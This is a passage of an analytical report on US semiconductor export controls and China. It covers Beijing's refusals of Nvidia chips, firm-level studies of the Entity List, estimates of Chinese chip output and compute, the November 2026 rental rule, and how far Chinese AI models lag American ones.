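Buckley and Barnes report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, this year made it a priority to acquire advanced chips and gather intelligence about them. Their sources are anonymous current and former officials of other governments. They say that Chen Yixin, the minister, created a team that reports directly to him and helps Chinese companies obtain and smuggle chips, and that the campaign has been under way for at least two years. Foreign officials have an interest in stressing the threat, but some of the evidence is public. In April 2026, Chen wrote in a party journal that the ministry should "deepen the struggle against blockades". Chinese spies had sought foreign technology for decades, so only the focus on chips and the team's direct reporting to the minister seem new.

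The party leadership's tone also changed. In October 2025 the party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. In January 2026 Xi repeated the phrase to the Politburo and asked for solutions to the "chokehold" problems "as swiftly as possible". Of the official Chinese texts, these come closest to the language of a crash programme. In December 2025 Reuters reported an unpublished rule requiring chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

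The STAR Market is harder to interpret. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and Cambricon, which designs AI chips, listed there in July 2020, two years before the broad controls. New listings then fell from more than 150 in 2021 to about 15 in 2024, mainly because the securities regulator slowed approvals across the stock market. In June 2025 the regulator made it easier for unprofitable companies in AI and other favoured fields to list, and two unprofitable AI chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, listed that December. This looks like a deliberate decision to steer savings into AI chips, but chip firms' share of listings is weak evidence of how much money moved, because that share would also have risen if the regulator had simply turned away more companies of other kinds.

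### Whether easing the controls would slow the programme

Relaxing the controls in 2025 and 2026 did not visibly reduce the Chinese state's drive for independence in chips. Opponents of the controls often argue that Washington could slow that drive by selling China more chips, since companies that can buy Nvidia's products have little reason to buy worse ones at home. The orders for H200s suggest that this is true of the companies, but the state blocked or rationed the chips and kept the companies as customers for Chinese designers.

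Before October 2022, Beijing did not refuse foreign chips. Chinese firms bought Nvidia's best chips freely while the state also funded a domestic industry. The refusals are therefore some of the best evidence that the controls changed Chinese policy. If so, the controls increased China's domestic effort, and lifting them later did not reverse the increase. In the earlier examples of denial, domestic output would keep growing at its higher rate after foreign supply returned.

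Part of the change would probably have happened anyway. Beijing had few domestic AI chips to protect in 2022 but several by 2025, and it has long sheltered new industries from foreign competitors once they had something to sell. Whether the sheltered firms improved is a separate question that depends on their research and how many usable chips they made.

The American offers were also poor tests of how China would respond to real relief from the controls. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July, and it attached a fee, a quota and case-by-case licences to the H200. Chinese planners could reasonably expect the same administration or the next one to reverse the decision. Beijing had little reason to believe that accepting the chips would secure its supply, so the offers lacked the assurance that Schelling argued a threat needs. Beijing might have responded differently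 to a stable treaty right to buy the chips, although the designers of Made in China 2025 wanted independence even when supply seemed secure.

China's refusals suggest that access to chips is a weaker reward for joining a halt after several years of denial. The offer in MIRI's draft would probably work best on countries with no chip industry to protect. A coalition would have to offer China something else as well, or would have needed to make the offer before Beijing invested so much in doing without foreign chips.

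The November 2026 rule may provide a better test. While Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia, Beijing could refuse the H200 without much harm to its AI developers. If the rule closes that route, refusing the H200 will hurt them more. If Beijing then admits large numbers of H200s, that would suggest its earlier refusals were sustainable only because companies could rent chips instead.

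## Firm-level studies of American export controls

Economists have tried to measure the effects of American export controls on companies' research, sales and productivity by comparing affected firms with similar unaffected ones.

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose that firms cut off from American supplies filed 100 patents a year before the controls and 130 afterwards, while similar firms that kept their supplies went from 100 to 120. The unaffected firms' increase of 20 is an estimate of what the affected firms would have gained anyway, so the estimated effect of the controls is 10. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given an effect of 30. The method assumes that the two groups would have grown alike without the controls. Researchers can check whether they grew alike beforehand, but not whether they would have continued to.

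The method also requires a comparison group of unrestricted firms. The Entity List leaves many such firms because it names individual organisations, but the October 2022 rules cover every Chinese buyer of advanced chips. Most of the evidence on Chinese firms therefore comes from studies of the Entity List or an older rule.

### The rule of 2007

The 49.1% rise in research spending that Liu and colleagues found comes from an unusually good comparison. In July 2006 BIS disclosed a draft rule restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. It dropped 18 of them before issuing the final rule in June 2007. Using data from 2000 to 2013, Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

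Relative to the other firms, affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers filled only part of the gap. Their patent applications rose by 41.3%, with private firms accounting for most of the increase, but their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the increased research effort led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

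The largest response came from Chinese firms that made the controlled goods and sold them to affected importers. Their applications for related patents rose by 361%, from about two a year per 100 firms to about nine. The data on who supplied whom begin only in 2014, so the study applies that year's network to earlier years. Some of these firms may have become suppliers because their research went well, which would exaggerate the effect.

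The rise in research spending is also less certain than the rise in patents. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with its closest match, the patent result held but the spending result was no longer statistically significant. BIS chose which goods to drop partly by their military relevance, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start.

### Chinese firms on the Entity List

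Studies of firms that BIS has put on the Entity List disagree even about the direction of the effect on innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) finds that blacklisting raises research spending and patent applications. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also finds that it stimulates innovation. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports a 16.58% rise in research intensity in the following year among publicly traded manufacturers.

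Other researchers find no such gain. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) conclude in the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* that blacklisting reduces both the number and the quality of a firm's patents. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) find in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that it does not raise research spending. Yu, Wang and Zhang find in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* that innovation fell at first and later rose.

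Two more studies look beyond innovation. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) measure the size and financial health of blacklisted companies. They work for MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. A Chinese journal article, *Peer Effects of US Entity List Sanctions on the Total Factor Productivity of Chinese Listed Companies*, examines productivity, meaning how much firms produce from a given amount of labour and capital.

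| Study | Affected firms | Comparison firms | Years | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Blacklisted companies on mainland stock exchanges | Other companies on those exchanges | 2017–2022 | More research spending and patent applications |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 blacklisted firms that file patents | Firms with similar characteristics and patent portfolios | 2006–2021 | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
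| Hayakawa and Yang | Blacklisted firms | Matched firms that escaped sanctions | 2015–2022 | No rise in research spending or intensity |
| Yu and colleagues | Stock-market companies that the controls touched | Other stock-market companies | 2010–2017 | Less innovation at first, more later |
| Albertson and colleagues | Blacklisted firms, public and private | Other Chinese firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment 33%, assets 36%; solvency unchanged |
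| *Peer Effects* | Stock-market companies in industries with blacklisted firms | Stock-market companies in other industries | 2016–2022 | Higher productivity |

### Why the results clash

The findings probably differ partly because the researchers had data on different firms. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a study of American and Chinese trade networks, identified 670 blacklisted Chinese entities, only 46 of them listed on the mainland stock market. Studies that use stock-market data therefore cover only a few dozen blacklisted firms, and these firms can raise money from investors when they lose a supplier. Cao and colleagues and Albertson and colleagues include private companies, and both find harm.

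Research intensity is normally research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise simply because revenue falls. A firm that spends 10 on research out of a revenue of 100 has an intensity of 10%. If it loses 58% of its revenue and keeps its research budget the same, its intensity rises to almost 24%, though it does no more research than before. A 16.58% rise in intensity together with a 58% fall in revenue would mean that research spending had roughly halved. The two estimates come from different samples, so they can't be combined to estimate the actual change in research spending. But higher intensity is poor evidence of a research surge unless we also know what happened to revenue.

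The estimated fall in revenue may be too large. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether blacklisted firms moved business to new companies, and any sales moved this way would look like losses. They also found that blacklisting shrinks firms without usually pushing them towards failure, but this could happen whether sales were lost or moved.

Patent counts can mislead because Chinese local governments have often rewarded firms for filing. A blacklisted firm that wants state support has even more reason to file, whether or not it has invented much. Liu and colleagues partly dealt with this for the 2007 rule by counting only invention patents that the patent office later granted, and these also rose. Cao and colleagues weight each patent by how often other patents cite it within three years, relative to similar patents, and find that blacklisted firms do worse.

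According to Cao and colleagues, the whole decline in patenting comes from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Blacklisting reduced those collaborations, and the firms' patenting fell with them. Firms that began with many patents lost less, as did firms in sectors where China was closer to the American level. This is a problem for a halt coalition, because denying technology to China would do the least harm to the firms best able to run a national AI programme.

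Patents also reflect where a company hopes to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields affected by American restrictions with unaffected ones, and finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields. American firms may have filed less there because they expected to sell less, even if they invented just as much.

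Yu and colleagues describe early harm followed by recovery. They argue that in the short run firms had to accept worse imported inputs, lost business abroad and had less money for research. This pattern does not seem to explain why Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues reach opposite results, because both studies follow firms for only a few years after the main wave of listings, which began in 2018.

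The studies agree much more about Chinese suppliers. Cao and colleagues find a modest rise in patents in the fields that feed technology into blacklisted ones, which is consistent with the suppliers' response to the 2007 rule. *Ripple Effect* finds that in the days around a listing, Chinese suppliers' share prices did 3.48% better than expected and American suppliers' did 2.93% worse. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) find that blacklisted Chinese firms formed roughly 50–60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than other Chinese firms did. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so Chinese suppliers seem to have replaced American ones, though the study's count of relationships does not measure whether the replacement parts were as good.

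### What can bias the comparisons

Subsidies that arrive at the same time as the controls can distort the estimates in two ways. If a firm would have received the money anyway, under an industrial plan that predates its listing, the estimated effect of the controls includes the effect of the plan. If the listing prompted the subsidy, the extra research is a real response to pressure, but it may come at other firms' expense. Suppose the state gives a blacklisted firm 5 million yuan for research and takes the money from a similar firm it used to support. A study comparing the two would report an increase of 10 million yuan, even though China's total research spending had not changed. Something like this may have happened in Russia. Albertson and colleagues describe research finding that sanctioned Russian firms received more subsidies, contracts and loans while other firms struggled to borrow.

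Stockpiling makes controls look harmless at first. In the study of the 2007 rule, affected firms' imports rose slightly before it took effect, possibly because the firms had seen the draft. A firm with two years of parts in stock can keep selling as usual, so a study that ends too soon will miss the damage. Additions to the Entity List usually take effect within about five days of the announcement, which leaves little time to stock up. But after BIS blacklisted Huawei in 2019, many other Chinese firms had good reason to stockpile before any announcement.

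Controls can also affect the firms used for comparison. Cao and colleagues find that unlisted Chinese firms in the same technology fields as blacklisted ones filed somewhat fewer patents. In the earlier example, suppose the controls reduced each comparison firm's output by five patents a year. Without the controls, each would have reached 125 patents, not 120, so the true effect on the affected firms is 5 rather than 10. For Cao and colleagues, this bias probably means that blacklisting did more harm than their main estimate suggests. The study of productivity, by contrast, finds gains among firms in the same industries as blacklisted ones. Using those firms as the comparison group would make the listings look more damaging than they were.

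The studies measure how much affected firms gained or lost relative to other firms. A country's total research can rise, fall or stay the same whatever that gap is, so the studies provide only limited evidence about a national programme.

### Chinese patents and Chinese science

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) studies China as a whole. It links 6.4 million Chinese invention patents to earlier scientific papers that contain the same technical phrases, and records which country's scientists wrote those papers. Between 2000 and 2025, the share of links to Chinese papers rose from 1% to 26%, and the share to American papers fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021. It also leads in semiconductors and AI, while the United States keeps a small lead in high-performance computing, quantum technology and biotechnology.

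These figures show a trend but do not isolate the effect of the controls. They include no comparison group that was not under the controls, and most of the 25 years came before the broad chip rules. American pressure may have hastened the shift, but two decades of growth in Chinese universities would have hastened it too.

Chen and Esposito conclude that restrictions on scientific knowledge are losing their force. Their evidence is strongest for recent ideas. By 2025, 46% of phrases that first appeared in the ten years before a patent originated in China and 12% in the United States. Of older phrases, 41% originated in the United States and 3% in China, though scientists everywhere can now use them. Chip controls, however, restrict access to machines more than to ideas.

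### American suppliers and their research

Controls also cost the firms that have to obey them. Crosignani and colleagues used annual accounts from 2007 to 2022 to compare American companies that had a Chinese customer on one of the BIS lists with American companies of similar size in the same industry whose Chinese customers were not listed. In the three years after a listing, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their employment by 6.6%, and their operating profit by about a quarter of its usual level. Their combined market value fell by about $130 billion. Capital spending held up, and the study did not measure research spending.

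The suppliers also went further than the rules required. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods or face controls next. A coalition that meant to withhold only AI chips could therefore disrupt a lot of ordinary trade, and its target would find it harder to believe that the pressure was only about AI.

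Revenue rose by roughly 15% at suppliers in allied countries that sold to blacklisted Chinese firms. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more lithography machines to China until the Dutch government restricted those sales.

The most direct evidence on research is CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which covers the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks and uses their earnings calls to identify those the controls affected. Affected companies spent 68% more on research in the two years after the October 2022 controls than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After the 2019 Huawei listing, both groups raised research spending by about 30%, and patent filings grew by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others.

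The gap of 41 percentage points after 2022 is very unlikely to be an effect of the controls. The affected companies largely sold chips and equipment for AI data centres, and CSIS suggests that rapidly growing demand there explains their spending. American subsidies for chipmaking also began around then. The sample may also be biased, because it consists of the companies in the index in September 2024, and one that had suffered badly might have dropped out by then. *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity* (Compton, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, applies difference-in-differences to the October 2022 controls and finds no significant effect on American manufacturers' research.

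Long's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, is more pessimistic. It uses an economic model to estimate that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China, leaving them less to spend on research. Such a break would be far more drastic than any step taken so far. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed study's authors, accepts that controls reduce American firms' profits but argues that the firms' position relative to foreign competitors matters more.

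A halt coalition would care less about that position than about whether its own chip industry would keep supporting the policy. The industry's good results after 2022 are weak evidence that it would, because the AI boom made up for the sales lost in China. An AI halt would probably end much of that boom, so suppliers would lose customers at home and in the holdout states at the same time.

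## Measurements of Chinese chips, computing power and AI models

The firm-level studies compare companies with one another, so we can't use them to measure what China as a whole can build. For that we need national figures on the chips its factories make, the compute its developers can use and the quality of its AI models. We then have to compare each figure with an estimate of what it would have been without the controls.

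### Huawei's chips and the factories that make them

Huawei designs China's most powerful AI chips, a line called Ascend, and now relies mainly on SMIC to make their processors. Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and Epoch expects it to ship 5.9 million in 2026. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's chips are more powerful. Epoch converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing power. On this measure, it expects Huawei to make about 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

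The newest Ascend chip, the 950, has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Much of the difference comes from manufacturing. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation fits 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a five-nanometre process this decade, because it cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and China probably won't have its own until after 2030. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that only 26% of SMIC's seven-nanometre chips are usable, against 90% at TSMC, according to Heffernan in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. That estimate is second-hand, and SMIC publishes no figure to check it against.

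High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but manufacturing problems leave only a fifth of its output usable, Hindustan Times reports. Epoch estimates where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
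| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of this year's chips therefore depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch assumes the old stock of it will be gone by the end of the year. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei could not sustain its growth once this happened, according to The Decoder. Huawei has since eased the shortage by designing a chip around slower memory, which works well enough for the early stage of answering a user's request but less well for most other tasks.

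Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), by a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, used 400,000 as its middle case and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. Epoch's later estimate for 2025 matches the aggressive case. McGuire's conclusion that China has a large chip deficit still holds, because he had calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing output. Many of the chips also contained foreign parts. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so the high number partly reflects evasion of export controls rather than Chinese manufacturing.

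### Forecasts to 2028 and beyond

Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their monthly output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2030. The Taiwanese news site UDN relays this from the Wall Street Journal in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. Output would have to grow by about 75% a year. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that a lack of manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028 and would probably ease after five years.

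Epoch expects Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow quickly, but Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as China produces, and Epoch expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, though, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would therefore produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply would raise Huawei's 2028 output from about 1% of Nvidia's to only about 11%.

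Huawei is more optimistic, saying its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). A launch date is weak evidence of how many chips will follow.

Market share can overstate the growth of Chinese chipmaking, because domestic firms' share also rises when foreign sellers leave. If Chinese firms make 40 of every 100 chips sold in the country and the foreign sellers then stop, the domestic share jumps to 100%, but buyers get 60 fewer chips. The bank UBS thinks domestic firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. Huawei alone had a fifth of the market in 2025, about double its share two years before. Nvidia's share was 39% in 2024, and the research firm Bernstein projects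 8% for 2026, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put Nvidia's share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

### Chip supply without the controls

SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had allowed the sale. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would then have bought many more and probably become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. CXMT would also have had better tools for making HBM. The claim about the first machine is solid, but the later ones are guesses that build on one another and assume SMIC would have learned to use the machines well. Still, it is hard to see why SMIC would be more advanced today without the best tools than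 with them.

Chinese firms would also have bought more foreign chips without the controls. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, and China almost certainly took more than 9% of the AI computing power Nvidia produced. Nine per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei will make that year. A fifth would be 4.6 million, about five times Huawei's output.

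Under Epoch's forecasts, Huawei would not replace even the lower of these amounts in 2028 without smuggling in a great deal of HBM. Huawei is the largest Chinese chip designer, and others would fill some of the gap. But if these forecasts are roughly right, Chinese chip supply has not yet reached the break-even point at which denial starts to backfire, and probably won't before the end of the decade.

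The calculation attributes one loss to American policy, although China's own decisions partly caused it. American rules have allowed some H200 sales since January 2026, but China has blocked or rationed them. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

### Compute from every source

Chinese developers also use legally imported chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad, so they have much more compute than domestic production suggests. Nobody has a reliable total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counted every channel of supply and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk doubts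 the figure is accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million in the autumn of 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Hindustan Times reports that IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute to renting and another fifth to smuggling. That leaves a little over half for legal imports and Chinese-made chips together.

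The smuggled share of China's compute is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute at the time. The lower figure is close to what indictments and press investigations document, so the true number is probably higher than that. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, accounts for $4.6 billion of the chips that C4ADS, an American non-profit, traced towards China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS also documented about $13 million of chips moving through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, and less than $10 million through Chinese universities and research institutions.

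Estimates of the American lead vary because they compare different things.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips that Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026 | About 25 times | Epoch AI |
| Compute available to the top American and Chinese labs in 2026 | About 16 times | IFP, in ServerNews |
| Total AI compute of the two countries in 2025 | About 7 times | Bernstein, in UDN |

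Comparisons of chip production show the widest gap because they leave out the American chips that Chinese firms smuggle, rent or already own. Using them is a sign that the controls leak, but it also shows how much Chinese AI still depends on chips that other countries can withhold. IFP expected American designs to make up about 65% of China's compute in 2027.

### What the November 2026 rule takes away

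ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting chips abroad supplies a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of what could train the most advanced models, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The second share is larger because the data centres abroad have newer chips in larger clusters. Nearly all the foreign capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia.

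The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for this trade. ChinaTalk expects it to delay the growth of China's frontier compute by about six months. The delay depends heavily on enforcement, and each further tenth of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show, and a generous reading of that exemption could let much of the trade continue. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had stepped down over a chip-diversion scandal.

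If the rule ended renting completely and nothing replaced it, IFP's forecast for 2027 would fall from 8.8 million H100-equivalents to 6 million. That is a third less, but still 30% more than China had in the autumn of 2026, so the rule could slow China's growth in compute considerably without reversing it.

Chinese companies began to describe the effects within days. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years and that it would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Both companies are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and their other businesses can cover the cost of the delay.

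The smaller labs have less protection, because they lose money and need new models to attract investors. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters source who said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Reuters reported the delay only a week after the rule took effect, so the rule may not be its only cause. A person familiar with another lab, Moonshot, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that succeeds, it will be the best evidence so far that Chinese hardware can train a frontier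 model.

These accounts support both sides of the argument about coercive pressure, because they describe a loss of capability, in the form of late models, as well as a rise in effort. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, calls the combined American measures a "total lockdown" in the short term, but also "a huge boost" that has made everyone more determined to switch to domestic chips. An online essay by Chen on the industry's "darkest hour" spread widely among insiders before it was taken down.

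### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

On 2 December 2026 the American research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, and sets out two scenarios for what Washington does next. In the transactional scenario, Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the rule on renting, closes the smuggling routes and withdraws the licences for the H200.

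| Scenario | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium finds that strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from six times to twelve. By 2030 the growth of Chinese chip output matters most. Under strict enforcement, the gap is 17 times if output grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly.

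In 2030, China would have 20% or 33% as much compute as the United States under the transactional scenario, and 6% or 20% under the strict one. The higher figure in each pair assumes fast growth in domestic chips. That growth and access to American chips would each raise China's percentage by about 14 points, so by 2030 fast domestic growth would just make up for losing American chips. These percentages come from rounded ratios and could easily be off by a few points.

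The table also provides a test of the claim that denial backfires. If strict enforcement causes the fast growth in Chinese output, and output would have grown slowly under the transactional policy, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would have kept China further behind before 2030, but from then on a coalition would face a rival with a rapidly growing domestic industry. If Chinese output grows at the same rate under both policies, strict enforcement leaves China with less compute in every year shown.

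Even the backfire case would be acceptable for a halt that began in 2027 and needed only three years, though not for a much longer one. Rhodium expects an outcome between the two scenarios, in which Washington commits to neither and Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. That may be worse for a coalition than either scenario, because China would have both a reason to replace American chips and time to use them in developing replacements.

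### How far Chinese models lag

The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in compute. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results on many tests, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. War on the Rocks, citing the Stanford AI Index, reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers, has narrowed from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the two sides as equal in AI models but the rich democracies and their partners as dominant in semiconductors.

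All of these figures are based on released models. American labs often keep their best systems in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so the true lag is probably longer. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this.

A small lag could mean that the controls have done little. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to serve those models to many users. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. But we might also see a seven-month lag if the controls did slow Chinese labs and the labs recovered part of the loss by learning from American ones.

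In December 2026 ChinaTalk tried to separate these effects. IFP had estimated, from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself put American labs about 13 months ahead. The observed lag is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference of roughly six and a half months to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs also save time by copying methods that American labs have already proven and by buying training data after its price has dropped. It concludes that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American progress in these ways.

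The estimate rests partly on a few distillation experiments, and it attributes almost everything that compute doesn't explain to American models. Moonshot denies that its gains came from distillation, and the Chinese government has rejected American accusations that Chinese developers distil models maliciously.

If American labs stopped, Chinese labs could keep learning from models already in use but would have nothing newer to copy. A state outside a halt would then progress more slowly than its present lag suggests, especially after it matched the last models released. Scher and colleagues thought a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months, and ChinaTalk's reasoning suggests it could gain somewhat more. However, ChinaTalk considered slower development and delayed releases, not a complete stop.

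By IFP's figures, each doubling of the compute gap corresponds to roughly three months of lead, since a sixteenfold gap is four doublings. On that basis, the doubling in Rhodium's strict scenario would put Chinese models about three months further behind in 2027. This is a small delay for a large loss of compute, but the estimate assumes that future capabilities will depend on compute as past ones did. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, labs with more compute could pull away faster.

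American companies have also made it harder to copy their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist quoted by Lin, says blocking distillation first affects the fine-tuning of intermediate releases, while losing rented compute mainly hurts the long training runs behind flagship models.

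### DeepSeek and the claim that scarcity breeds efficiency

DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 seemed to match OpenAI's o1, a leading American model, with a fraction of the computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the argument that followed, that DeepSeek had overcome the export controls through innovation and the controls therefore rested on a false assumption about how much hardware a competitive model needs. In a stronger version of the argument, the controls caused the innovation by forcing Chinese engineers to use limited hardware more efficiently.

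DeepSeek trained R1 and the model it was based on, V3, on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rule, so its engineers had a clear reason to get more from weak hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese research more broadly shifted after the 2022 controls, relative to American research, towards efficient fine-tuning, compression and other ways of saving compute. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also made more copies of open-source language-model projects to work on. Their increase exceeded that of American developers by 0.131 copies per project per week, or about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks.

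Jin and colleagues call these results associations. ChatGPT also appeared within weeks of the October 2022 controls and changed AI research everywhere. In testimony to Congress, Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency to limited compute, limited capital and Beijing's own priorities, and the last two would have existed without any controls.

There is also a good argument that a shortage of compute slows innovation overall, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and calls such a gap a huge handicap. American labs can also adopt whatever efficient methods Chinese labs publish and run them on far more chips. In a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said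 the company's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips.

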